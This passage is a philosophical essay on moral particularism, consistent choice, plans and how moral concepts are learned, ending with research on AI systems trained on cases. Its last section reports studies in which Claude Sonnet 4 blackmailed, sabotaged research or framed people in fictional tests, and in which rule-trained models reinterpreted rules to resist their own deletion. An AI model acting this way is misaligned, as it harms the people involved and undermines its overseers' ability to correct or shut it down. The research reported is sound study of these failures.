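Kolodny could accept all this. The conflict is evidence of a mistake, so when the judge checks, she is responding to her evidence, and we need not suppose that she values coherence for its own sake. Whether or not she also values it that way, she has to look for conflicts between cases, and she will not find them if she forgets each case before she turns to the next. In *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, Trpin and Justin simulate inquirers who similarly treat a drop in coherence as a sign that something has gone wrong, even when they cannot tell what.

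Coherence is much less useful when mistakes are not independent. If the judge had learned about the drug from a textbook that wrongly called it harmless, she would have believed this in both cases and found no contradiction. Prejudices can go unnoticed in the same way.

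## Whether choices that depend on context can be consistent over time

Someone whose beliefs and verdicts never contradict each other may still make inconsistent choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Jay, who can take one of three jobs. Job A is very stimulating but pays badly, job B is somewhat stimulating and pays decently, and job C is dull but pays very well. Jay prefers A to B because the difference in pay is too small to make him give up a very stimulating job, and he prefers B to C for a similar reason. But he prefers C to A because the difference in pay is large enough to outweigh C's dullness.

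Each preference is understandable, and Jay reached each one by looking at what mattered in that comparison. A case-by-case judge could easily end up in the same position, since she expects a feature's importance to vary with context.

### Two conditions on consistent choice

Decision theorists usually require preferences to be transitive. Writing x ≻ y for "she prefers x to y", the condition is:

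- If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z.

Jay violates it, because A ≻ B and B ≻ C, but C ≻ A.

Contraction consistency is a condition on choices from larger and smaller sets. If someone chooses an option from a large set, she must still choose it from any smaller set that contains it. A diner who picks the fish from a menu of fish, steak and pasta should still pick the fish when the kitchen runs out of steak. If c(T) stands for what she chooses from the set T, the condition is:

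- If S ⊆ T, x ∈ S and x ∈ c(T), then x ∈ c(S).

Jay cannot satisfy this condition either. If he takes A when all three jobs are open, he should also take A when only A and C are open, but he takes C. If he takes B from the three, he should also take B over A, but he does not. If he takes C from the three, he should also take C over B, but he does not.

This is a problem for Jay even if he chooses only once, because whichever job he takes, he would prefer one of the others. A judge with moral preferences like his would have to admit that she had passed over a better option, whatever she chose.

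### The money pump

The best-known argument against preferences like Jay's dates from 1955. Suppose Jay has job A and £100, and a corrupt manager will move him to another job for £1 per move. Jay prefers C to A, so he pays to move to C and has £99 left. He prefers B to C, so he pays to move to B. He prefers A to B, so he pays to move back to A. He now has his original job and £97, and given his preferences, he would pay for the same moves again.

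Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells a similar story about a corrupt dean and sets out what an argument of this kind has to assume. The main assumptions are:

- Jay prefers each job to the next by some margin, so there is some amount he would pay to switch.
- His preferences stay the same throughout, and he knows in advance what offers he will get.
- What it is rational for him to choose depends only on the options still open to him, and not on those he has already passed up.
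- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for nothing.
- If a set of preferences would force someone to do this in any possible situation, the preferences are irrational even if that situation never arises.

The simple pump fails if Jay thinks ahead. Suppose the manager will make the three offers in order and stop as soon as Jay refuses one. If Jay got as far as the last offer, he would accept it and end up with A and £97. He would therefore refuse the second offer, because accepting it leads to A and £97, while refusing it leaves him with C and £99, which he prefers. Accepting the first offer therefore gets him C and £99. He thinks C is worth the £1, so he accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and ends up with a job he prefers to the one he had.

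Other pumps work against people who think ahead. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes one that depends on a persistent exploiter, though he questions whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, offer another. In a version for Jay, the manager first offers to let him keep job A for £1. If Jay refuses, the manager offers him B for nothing, and if he refuses that too, C for nothing.

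Jay knows that he would accept C at the end, since he prefers it to A. The middle offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the opening offer a choice between A with £99 and B with £100. Jay prefers A to B by enough to pay £1, so he ends up with A and £99. He could have kept A and all his money by refusing all three offers.

Jay might try to avoid the pump by deciding at the start to refuse every offer. Gustafsson replies that Jay would still prefer C to A when the last offer came, so he would have to act against his preference to refuse it. If his decision changed that preference, he would avoid the pump, but only by giving up his cyclic preferences, which Gustafsson thinks he should do anyway.

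Another reply, in the online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, is that the standard pump works only on someone who treats each choice in isolation. Jay could remember that he began in job A and refuse to pay to get it back. Gustafsson answers that the money Jay has already spent is gone whatever he does next, so when he has B and £98, all that matters is whether he would rather have A and £97, which he would.

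This answer is reasonable about money but less so about morals, where the past often matters in itself. If Jay had promised a colleague that he would stay in job B, he could not dismiss the promise just because it was in the past. Gustafsson could accept this by including the promise in the description of the options, so that Jay chooses between keeping his word in B and breaking it in A. But then what a description may include matters a great deal.

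### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that no pattern of choices is consistent or inconsistent in itself. To judge whether someone's choices are consistent, we need to know something besides the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote Sen's best-known example. A dinner guest can have the last apple in the basket or nothing, and she politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Let x be taking nothing, y one apple and z the other. Her choices are:

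- c({x, y}) = {x}
- c({x, y, z}) = {y}

She violates contraction consistency because she chooses y from the larger set but not from the smaller one, yet anyone who knows table manners can see that she is not confused.

Politeness can produce a cycle as well. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) describes a guest who chooses one of two desserts and leaves the other for her host. She takes a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. But between the two apples, she takes the small one.

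In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine, which he does not want, changes his opinion of the household. He learns something from the longer list of options, whereas the guest with the apples already knew everything relevant about the fruit.

Sen (2012) argues in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* that the idea is bizarre. This helps the case-by-case judge, because her critics cannot show that she is inconsistent just by listing her choices. They also have to show that she had no good reason for the pattern. But she cannot defend herself with the list alone either, since a guest who always took the last apple would satisfy contraction consistency and still be rude.

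Bossert and Suzumura think we can keep the usual conditions if we apply them after taking the norm into account. We first remove from each set the options the norm forbids, and then ask whether a single preference could explain the choices made from what remains. The norm forbids taking the last apple, so the guest can only take nothing from the smaller set, and this no longer conflicts with her taking an apple from the larger one. However, the method works for any norm, even an absurd one. A man who made erratic choices could claim to follow a norm that forbade whatever he had turned down each time. Bossert and Suzumura do not recommend such norms, but their method does not exclude them.

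### When does context make a new option?

John Broome raised the same problem for people who defend odd preferences by describing the options more finely. In his example, which Mamou retells, Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. He denies that this is a cycle. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is cowardly, he explains, whereas staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is not. Maurice therefore has four options, and he ranks them consistently:

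- home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering

Maurice's explanation is plausible, but Broome asks where such explanations will end. Jay could equally say that having job A when he might have had B is a different option from having job A when he might have had C. If any difference in context can make a new option, anyone can explain away any cycle of preferences, so transitivity rules nothing out.

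Broome suggests two ways to prevent this. We could count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Alternatively, we could allow any distinction but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in such a way. On either view, Maurice's preferences are acceptable if he has reason to avoid cowardice, but not if he distinguishes the two ways of staying at home only because the brochure for Rome was blue.

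In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses this argument against philosophers who hold that no single preference is irrational but some combinations are. They cannot accept either limit, because each implies that a person may be wrong to prefer one particular thing to another. A particularist does not have this problem, because she already believes that some differences are reasons and others are not.

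James Dreier proposes a weaker limit that depends on whether Maurice himself cares about the difference. Maurice's preferences would be irrational if he had simply failed to notice that they were circular. Dreier's limit seems too weak for moral choices, because people can care about the wrong things. An official may sincerely care whether an applicant is his cousin, but that does not make giving a permit to a cousin a different kind of act from giving one to a stranger.

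Broome's limit is general, but it does not specify which differences give someone a reason. The requirement to treat like cases alike is similar, since it is of little use to anyone who cannot already recognise a relevant difference. Maurice has to judge whether staying at home this weekend would be cowardly. If storms are forecast, it may just be sensible, and he can work this out without a principle about courage.

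He may think about cowardice only after someone has pointed out the cycle, and then settle on whatever difference gets him out of it. Transitivity would then never reveal a mistake. He can guard against this with Goldman's test of whether a difference matters in other choices. If he cannot think of any other choice in which he would worry about being a coward, such as turning down a sailing trip, he should suspect that he has made the difference up.

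### Two careers, neither finished

A series of choices can be wasteful without involving a cycle. Sometimes the reasons for two options do not rank them, so neither is better, but they are not equally good either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kay, who is choosing between six days at the beach with her children and a two-month painting course. Neither is better for her. If they were equally good, a seventh day at the beach would make the holiday better than the course, but it does not.

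Suppose a woman of 20 is choosing between becoming a doctor and a furniture maker, and her reasons do not rank the two careers. A couple of years more or less in either would not change this. Each career takes four years of training, and she will retire at 60. If she leaves a course and later returns to it, she must start again from the beginning. She starts training in medicine, but every two years she reconsiders and switches.

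| Her age | If she continues | If she switches |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 36 years as a doctor | 34 years as a furniture maker |
| 24 | 34 years as a furniture maker | 32 years as a doctor |
| 26 | 32 years as a doctor | 30 years as a furniture maker |
| 28 | 30 years as a furniture maker | 28 years as a doctor |

At 30, she is halfway through medicine for the third time and has no qualification. Her longest possible career is now 28 years, as a doctor, when she could have had 36. This is plainly worse, yet each time she switched, she chose an option no worse than the one she gave up. The trustees of a village fund could waste its money in the same way by half-building a clinic, then a school, then another clinic.

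In *Are intentions reasons?* (2001), Broome describes a case in which God has told Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Broome assumes that the reasons for obeying God and for saving Isaac do not rank the two options. It is therefore permissible for Abraham to set out for the mountain, and also permissible for him to turn back when he reaches it. But if he turns back, he has badly damaged his son's trust for nothing, and it would have been better never to set out.

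Gustafsson finds it hard to see how a series of choices could be irrational if neither the individual choices nor the beliefs and preferences behind them were. He concludes that the preferences are irrational, and that a rational person comparing any two options would either prefer one or be indifferent between them. If the woman had been indifferent at 20, the two years she had already spent on medicine would have given her a reason to continue at 22.

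That is a lot to ask of her. She may have thought carefully about both careers and found no basis for ranking them, and forcing a ranking would only hide this. Anyone who agrees with Ross that there is no general scale for comparing duties should expect many such pairs. It seems more natural to say that her preferences were reasonable but the way she made her choices was missing something.

### Plans and policies

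Michael Bratman thinks the woman lacks a plan she takes seriously. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), he points out that almost everything people do intentionally is part of some longer plan, most of which they haven't yet worked out. Once the woman has settled on medicine, she no longer has to choose a career, but she does have to work out how to pay for the training. She can also rule out a job abroad that would clash with it.

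Bratman holds that people are under some rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. At 22, the woman still has no reasons that rank one career above the other, but she has a plan and no problem with it, so she should carry on. If she found that she fainted at the sight of blood, she could reconsider. Bratman calls this "a modest plan conservatism" in *Rational Planning Agency* (2017). His defense is partly that planning is useful and partly that it helps people govern their own lives over time.

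Bratman also asks planners to consider how they will see matters later, which is meant to help with temptation. In a story by Warren Quinn, a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he can receive $10,000 for moving up one setting, but he can never go back down. He cannot feel the difference between adjacent settings, so he always prefers to move up, although the highest settings are agony and no amount of money would make up for them. If he plans to stop at a low setting, he will be tempted to go one higher when he gets there. Bratman advises keeping to the plan, because if the man gives in whenever he is tempted, he will end up at a setting he bitterly regrets.

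A policy is a plan for situations that recur. The woman might adopt a policy of never reconsidering her career in the middle of a course. This policy is general, but it is an intention rather than a claim about what makes acts right or wrong, so it is not a moral principle. She can drop it without concluding that it was false, and she need not think that other students should adopt it. A particularist can therefore have policies, but following one would mean no longer weighing everything afresh in each case.

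The main objection is that a past decision gives no new reason to stick to it. The woman's two years of training already give her a reason to continue, because she will qualify sooner. Her earlier decision to become a doctor seems to add nothing to that. If deciding to do something were enough to create a reason for it, people could give themselves reasons to do foolish things just by deciding to. Gustafsson considers a version of plan conservatism much like Bratman's, which requires people to keep to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it. He replies that if someone prefers neither option to the other, it is hard to see why choosing either would be irrational.

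A puzzle by Gregory Kavka supports the objection. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day, but she will have the money before the afternoon and can keep it without drinking. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen think that if she was right to plan to drink the toxin, she should drink it. Many people find this absurd, because by then drinking it would do her no good.

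Broome denies that intentions are reasons, but holds that a person must act consistently with an intention until she gives it up. She may give it up without a reason. Under this requirement, the woman could not enrol on the furniture course while she still intended to become a doctor. But she could give up medicine at 22, furniture at 24 and medicine again at 26, so the requirement would not prevent the waste.

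The objection seems right about a single decision. If the woman could be sure of finishing the furniture course, switching once at 22 would be fine. But if she switches whenever she reasonably can, she will switch again at 24, and she has good reason not to spend her life that way. The reason is the years she would lose, and it doesn't depend on her having made a decision at 20. A plan is useful because it lets her act on this reason at a particular time.

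Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that she needs even a plan. Their example is someone who takes a break from writing an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing will never determine whether he finishes, but if he goes on long enough he will run out of time. He doesn't need to decide beforehand when to stop, as long as he stops soon enough. Similarly, the woman could switch once or twice and still have a good career, and there may be no particular switch she must avoid. But she has to keep count, because the choice she faces at 28, on its own, looks much like the one she faced at 22.

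## How a mind that has learned from cases judges new ones

A case-by-case judge needs memory to keep count of her own choices and to recall what earlier cases taught her to look for. She has to apply those lessons to cases that differ from all the earlier ones. A child who has learned not to laugh at a classmate's stammer must work out whether she may laugh at a friend who has fallen into a pond. It is easy to see how the first case could help with the second if it taught her a principle. Nate Jackson (2016) thinks particularism would face a serious objection if it could not make sense of moral education.

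Dancy thinks earlier cases can inform a judge's verdict but do not constrain it. In his view, people who insist on matching an earlier decision sometimes ignore the facts and do something plainly unjust. Benedict Smith's *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* (2006) describes a difficulty like Hume's problem of induction. If a feature that counted against an act yesterday might just as well have counted in its favour, yesterday's case seems to support no belief about today's. The judge would have to start afresh each time with what Onora O'Neill calls "mere, sheer perception". Smith considers this a caricature of particularism, but particularists still have to explain what a judge takes from one case to the next.

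### The argument from learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, begin with someone who hears that an act broke a promise and concludes that it was wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and decides that the act was right. Later still, she learns that many more people died as a result, and returns to her first verdict. Every new fact is non-moral, yet she knows what to make of it, though probably nobody ever taught her about this combination. Their argument against particularism is roughly as follows:

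1. People learn words such as "right" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply these words correctly to new cases.
3. They could not do this unless right acts had something in common, which they latched on to when they learned the word.
4. Moral words apply because of how things are in non-moral respects, so what right acts have in common must be non-moral.
5. Therefore, right acts share a non-moral pattern.

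Philosophers who deny the conclusion say that the moral is shapeless with respect to the non-moral. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains why particularists seem to need this claim. If all right acts shared some non-moral feature, such as producing the most happiness, a principle could connect that feature with rightness. Dancy says he does not mean his own particularism this way, but many particularists hold that nobody could codify morality in non-moral terms.

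Shapelessness is a stronger claim than it may seem, because it rules out any non-moral pattern in the things a moral word applies to, even one too complicated for anyone to put into words. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, distinguishes what a word means from what it applies to. "Good" does not mean "pleasant", and someone can understand the word without believing that pleasure is good. But if all and only pleasant things were good, good things would still have a non-moral shape. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. McDowell claims only that there may be no way to group the things a moral word applies to in non-moral terms.

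Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore have the harder task, because they say there must be a pattern, while their critics can reply that people might have learned moral words without one.

### What games have in common

Wittgenstein observed that games seem to have no feature that makes them all games. They resemble each other as members of a family do, where two may share a nose and another two a way of walking. If "right" works like "game", people can learn the word even though right acts have nothing in common. Jackson, Pettit and Smith accept the comparison but deny that it helps particularists, because even games have what they call a disjunctive commonality, a shared feature of the form "this or that or the other".

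Tennis and chess are contests between opponents. Chess and patience are table games. Patience and throwing a ball against a wall are solitary amusements. None of these features belongs to all four games, but each game has at least one of them. So all four share the feature of being a contest between opponents, a table game or a solitary amusement.

Any four things trivially share the feature of being one of those four, but Tsu replies on behalf of Jackson, Pettit and Smith that they need not mean a feature of that kind. A list of the four games does not help us classify a fifth, whereas the three features give us some reason to call darts a game, because darts players compete to win. But the features also cover a lawsuit, which is a contest between opponents, and reading a novel, which is a solitary amusement. A disjunction that included every game and nothing else would have to be much longer,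 and nobody has produced one. Jackson, Pettit and Smith do not try to produce it, but infer that it exists from people's ability to recognise new games.

Even if there is such a pattern among right acts, but one nobody can state, it may not count as a principle. Leibowitz (2008), in *A Defense of a Particularist Research Program*, argues that a principle must do more than be true and have no exceptions. A complete list of right acts, described in non-moral terms, would meet both conditions, but like the endless "or" statement derived from supervenience, it would not explain why any act is right. If the pattern behind "right" were like this list, finding it would not refute particularism in any interesting sense.

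A pattern that nobody can state could still be a principle if it explained why acts are right, just as a law of physics might be true and explanatory but too complicated for any human to grasp. It would then be a standard of rightness that nobody could use as a guide. A judge could not check a doubtful verdict against it, and two judges who disagreed could not cite it. So even if the argument from learning succeeds, it does not provide a principle that would help a case-by-case judge stay consistent.

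### Learning a word without finding a common feature

Tsu reports Jay Garfield's objection that if people learned moral words by recognising a common feature, the feature would have to be simple and clear enough to learn, so somebody should have stated it by now. This is not entirely convincing, because people can learn things they cannot state. Most people recognise a friend's face at once, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. Still, Tsu is right that Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to explain how people learn to recognise something so complex.

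Dancy's suggestion that people learn moral words from typical examples draws on the work of the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. Her subjects quickly identified a robin as a bird but took longer with a penguin. It is unclear why the penguin would take longer if they were simply checking for a feature that all birds share. Perhaps people likewise judge whether an act is wrong by how closely it resembles typical lies, thefts and beatings.

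Rosch's results are good evidence about how people classify things, but weaker evidence about whether those things have something in common. It may take someone longer to see that 7,431 is odd than that 3 is, although all odd numbers fit one exact definition. Penguins and robins both have feathers, even if a child learning the word "bird" pays more attention to flying. And if people call an act wrong when it is similar enough to typical wrong acts, that similarity is itself a pattern, though perhaps only in how people judge.

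John Horty offers another account, in which understanding "bird" involves knowing defaults and when they fail. A default is a generalisation that supports inferences we may later withdraw. If someone tells us that Tweety is a bird, we infer that Tweety flies, but we withdraw the conclusion if we then hear that Tweety is a penguin. Flying can therefore be part of what we know about birds even though some birds don't fly. Tsu argues that Jackson, Pettit and Smith cannot adopt this account, because a feature that only some birds have is not a commonality.

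Horty's account fits the promise example surprisingly well. The broken promise supports the conclusion that the act was wrong, the life it saved defeats that conclusion, and the many more deaths it caused reinstate it. The judge could have learned how these facts usually bear on each other without learning a feature that all wrong acts share. However, in *A Matter of Principle*, Schroeder (2007) thinks that defaults may suit generalists better than particularists. Horty's theory has general principles about when one default defeats another, and it uses them to predict when a reason will disappear, grow stronger or grow weaker. If the theory is correct, reasons can vary with context because underlying rules govern how they vary.

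On McDowell's account, people can extend a word to new cases because a common way of life has given them a shared sense of which cases are alike. Tsu gives the example of an old man who dances in colourful costumes for his parents. A Chinese observer may see this as an act of filial piety, but a foreigner could watch several such performances and notice everything they have in common without understanding why anyone would call them pious.

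Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that McDowell's point concerns evaluation in general, though philosophers often discuss it in connection with specific words such as "tactful". Some philosophers think "tactful" combines a non-evaluative description with an expression of approval. If so, someone who saw no value in sparing people's feelings could in principle learn the description alone and identify tactful acts as reliably as anyone. Roberts argues that anyone who denies that the word can be separated into these parts is also committed to shapelessness, and with it to holism and particularism.

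Jackson, Pettit and Smith could agree that the foreigner has to join in a way of life to learn the word "piety" and still hold that pious acts share a pattern. McDowell does not rule this out, but his explanation of how people learn moral words doesn't require such a pattern. That is enough to cast doubt on the third step of their argument.

One could object that people with the same upbringing respond in the same way to cases new to all of them. Their brains must be reacting to features of the new case, and since brains are finite, there must be some regularity in how they react. That seems true, but it is a regularity in people's verdicts and not necessarily in what is right. A whole village might consistently extend the word "honourable" to duels and be mistaken.

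### Do words need similar things to apply to?

Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue from what they regard as a platitude, that words apply because of how things are. If two acts are alike in non-moral respects, we expect the same moral word to apply to both, and if two very different acts get the same word, we expect a reason. This is why people ask those who defend abortion why they oppose infanticide, and ask those who reject contraception as unnatural why they do not object to spectacles. If right acts had nothing non-moral in common, Jackson, Pettit and Smith say, we would be applying one word to "a mess", and it would be incredible that we managed to use it consistently.

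Tsu replies that people consistently apply the word "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition. The two share the feature of being either jadeite or nephrite, but this is as trivial as saying that stealing and killing are both either stealing or killing. The example is imperfect because both minerals are tough and take a good polish, which is presumably why carvers treated them alike. But this supports Tsu's other point, that the platitude is empty until we have a measure of similarity. A chemist and a carver could disagree about whether jadeite and nephrite are alike, and both could be right by their own measures.

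Moral cases raise the same problem. A surgeon and a mugger may both cut a man's stomach with a blade, while a nurse who withholds a drug because the patient is allergic to it may move less than either. The surgeon's movements resemble the mugger's, but the surgeon's aim resembles the nurse's. The questions about infanticide and spectacles are fair, but answering them requires a relevant difference between cases, and Goldman's judge, who compares cases without relying on rules, already accepts that she must give one.

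Väyrynen doubts that shapelessness would have the dramatic consequences both sides expect. Many philosophers of mind think that creatures with very different bodies could all feel pain, and that the physical states involved might share nothing except the part they play in the creatures' lives. "Pain" would then be shapeless with respect to the physical. Yet children learn the word, and psychologists can still look for rough laws that connect pain with injury. If moral words are shapeless in the same way, people can learn them without a non-moral pattern, as particularists say, but useful generalisations about morals may still be possible.

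### Going on in the same way

Wittgenstein's pupil, who was told to add 2 and went from 1000 to 1004, shows how little a finite set of examples can settle. Write f(n) for the number in the nth place. His teacher had in mind the rule f(n) = 2n. But what the pupil wrote fits a different rule:

- f(n) = 2n, if n is 500 or less
- f(n) = 4n − 1000, if n is more than 500

Both rules put 2 in the first place, 4 in the second and 1000 in the five-hundredth. In the next place, the teacher's rule gives 1002 and the other gives 1004. The teacher could have checked all 500 numbers without discovering that the pupil had learned the wrong rule. Checking 5,000 would not have been enough either, since another wrong rule would match the teacher's for all 5,000 and differ at the next number.

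Saul Kripke turned this into a sceptical argument. Suppose someone asks the teacher how she knows she has always meant "add 2" and not the pupil's rule. Her past answers fit both. She may remember telling herself to take the same step every time, but she learned the words "the same step" from examples too, and the pupil could say that he took the same step, as he understands it. Kripke concluded that no fact about her past settles which rule she meant.

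Suppose a girl has learned the word "cruel" from a hundred examples, all involving people or pets, and then sees a boy pulling the legs off a live crab. Her examples fit both "causing needless pain to any creature" and "causing needless pain to people or pets". McDowell says that consistency in any area requires a particular view of what counts as "going on doing the same thing" there, but the hundred examples do not include such a view.

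The same problem arises for principles. If the girl's parents had told her never to cause needless pain, she would still have to know what counts as pain and when it is needless, and she learned those words from examples too. A generalist who argues that past verdicts cannot determine the next one must say the same of past uses of a principle.

Tsu uses the problem against Jackson, Pettit and Smith, who say that people could not apply "right" so consistently unless right acts had something in common. If applying a word consistently only means following some rule, consistency is too easy to achieve, since any series of verdicts follows some rule. Tsu's example is a version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to whatever looks green if examined up to today and whatever looks blue if examined later. A person could use "grue" with perfect consistency, even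 though it would apply to green-looking things today and blue-looking things tomorrow.

But the problem does not show that all continuations are equally good. The pupil made a mistake, and so would anyone who excused the boy because crabs were not among the examples. Nor does it prove that morality is shapeless. According to Väyrynen, it may show that we cannot discover a non-moral pattern just by reflecting on what moral words mean, but there could still be one to discover in another way.

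It also does not show that principles are useless, since stating a principle makes it easier to see where people disagree. Once the girl's parents have said that needless pain is what matters, she and the boy can argue about whether crabs feel pain, and might even find out. If all they have is a hundred verdicts, they must first agree on what the verdicts have in common.

### Does wisdom need a short list of reasons?

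McKeever and Ridge's argument in *Principled Ethics* (2006) does not depend on how people learn words. It starts from the fact that people sometimes know what is right although they can take in only a limited number of facts. Leibowitz reconstructs the first stage as follows. Suppose a woman knows that she was right to miss lunch because a cyclist needed her help, and she can list the reasons that made it right. We can then say that any act is right if it has the same reasons in its favour, nothing about the situation stops them from being reasons, and there are no other moral reasons. This principle has no exceptions, and holists can accept it.

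Leibowitz doubts that it is a genuine moral principle. It seems to add little to supervenience, which particularists already accept. The woman also may not be able to list her reasons. If her knowledge is a skilled grasp of the situation, like a good driver's feel for a wet road, it may not consist of separate facts that anyone could write down.

In the second, more ambitious stage, McKeever and Ridge say that a practically wise person can judge correctly in new circumstances as long as she has full information about them. She could not do this if there were endlessly many things to check, so there must be fairly few features that can be moral reasons and fairly few conditions that can defeat them. If so, it should be possible to replace "nothing stops them from being reasons" with a list of those conditions.

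A short list of features would not be enough by itself. If only 20 features ever mattered, and each was either present or absent, there would still be 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. A judge who decided ten cases a day for 50 years would decide 182,500, so she would never meet most combinations. She can judge new cases reliably only if the features combine in a fairly regular way, so that the combinations she has met are a guide to the others.

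Schroeder is not persuaded that wisdom requires the ability to judge correctly in every new situation. People can have some moral knowledge even if no one has this ability, so particularists can reject McKeever and Ridge's ideal of wisdom without becoming sceptics. He thinks people's ability to judge the characters in novels supports the ideal better, since readers often do this well even when they have never been in the characters' circumstances.

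His more important reply concerns reasons for belief. McKeever and Ridge allow that almost anything can be a reason to believe almost anything else, and that almost anything can defeat such a reason. Mud on a man's boots may be a reason to believe that he was in the garden, until we learn that he borrowed the boots, or that it rained in the street. People know a great deal about where others have been without having a short list of what might matter, so perhaps they can manage without one in ethics too. Schroeder makes a similar point about the first stage. Someone who has seen many white swans may be justified in concluding that all swans are white, even if there is no true principle about when such a conclusion follows.

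This is a good reply, but people can draw conclusions from mud on boots because the physical world is fairly regular. If mud appeared on boots for a different reason every time, we could learn nothing from it. McKeever and Ridge therefore seem right that reliable judgment needs regularity, but they seem to overestimate how much. A judge who is right in 95 per cent of new cases needs morality to be regular in the sorts of cases she usually meets. The remaining 5 per cent could still contain endless exceptions that no finite list would fully capture.

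Generalists can always answer a counterexample by adding it to the list of exceptions. Leibowitz objects that such a list explains nothing, even if it eventually becomes complete. He compares the search for principles to two episodes in astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, the astronomer Le Verrier kept the laws and inferred an unknown planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune where he said it would be. When Mercury strayed too, he again proposed unseen matter. Astronomers searched in vain for a planet they called Vulcan until Einstein explained Mercury's motion without it in 1915. Undiscovered moral principles may exist, as Neptune did, or may not, like Vulcan, and Leibowitz thinks it would be rash to decide yet.

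### Systems trained on cases

Dancy suggested that neural networks might help explain how someone could learn morals without principles. A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting many numbers, so nobody has to write a rule for it. In 2006, the philosopher Marcello Guarini explored the suggestion in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*. He trained small networks on cases of killing and letting die, each labeled acceptable or unacceptable, and then tested them on new cases. Guarini concluded that a system can classify some moral cases without consulting principles, but that principles best explain how people revise their classifications.

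The first conclusion helps to answer Garfield, since it shows that a learner can learn a pattern from examples even if nobody has stated it. But it does not support shapelessness. A trained network is a long but finite formula that turns descriptions into verdicts, so its verdicts must fit a pattern, though that pattern may not explain why any killing is wrong.

Guarini's second conclusion concerns classifications that come into doubt. Suppose someone accepts letting a patient die to end his suffering but rejects killing him for the same reason, and then begins to wonder whether the difference matters. A programmer can change a label and retrain the network, but can't get a reason for the change from the network. So a judge needs more than skill at classifying, but she may not need principles, because she could instead look for other pairs of cases in which killing and letting die seem to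 differ, as Goldman recommends.

Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, can handle much richer cases. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 of them on 302 dilemmas in which someone could do good by breaking a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then changed each dilemma in up to three ways: spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with people close to the agent. Nearly all the models chose to break the rule more often after these changes, in most cases by 5 to 15 percentage points.

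Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. Personal ties shifted people's judgments most, by 12.2 points, followed by vivid suffering at 10.5 and explicit benefits at 8.3, whereas most of the models responded most to explicit benefits. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas poorly predicted how it would respond to the changes. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65 per cent of the original dilemmas and OpenHermes, a small open model, on 35 per cent, but OpenHermes's shifts were closer to people's for two of the three changes.

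These results illustrate how two judges can agree on familiar cases and disagree on new ones, but they are not evidence for holism. A model that breaks a rule more often when its family is in danger may treat the rule as a weaker reason, or it may give the rule the same weight and count the danger as a separate reason to break it. Sauter and Schirmer also did not test how much morally irrelevant changes would shift the models' choices, so some of the shifts may not reflect sensitivity to anything morally relevant. The results also don't show which shifts were improvements.

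An experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) comes closer to Wittgenstein's problem. They gave models different documents about the values they were meant to have, then trained them on identical examples of good behaviour. The models adopted different values depending on the documents they had been given. So the same examples can be continued in different ways in practice as well as in theory. Stated rules did not remove the problem. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* reports that models given only rules tended to reinterpret them to justify harmful acts. A model might, for instance, count its own deletion as the sort of irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. Explaining the values behind the rules worked better.

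*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training on examples with training on examples that include reasons. The researchers put Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by Anthropic, in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

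They got a better result from conversations that looked much less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This training matched the best result from the close cases with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

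This is some evidence against the idea that enough correct verdicts will teach a learner to judge new cases. It is weaker evidence that the learner needs principles. A particularist would also want a student to learn why an act was wrong, and could say that the reasons in a good example apply to that case and need not apply in every other case. Kutasov and colleagues did not compare case-specific reasons with general ones, and because Claude could see the constitution when it rewrote the advice, the most successful examples may have taught some principles too.

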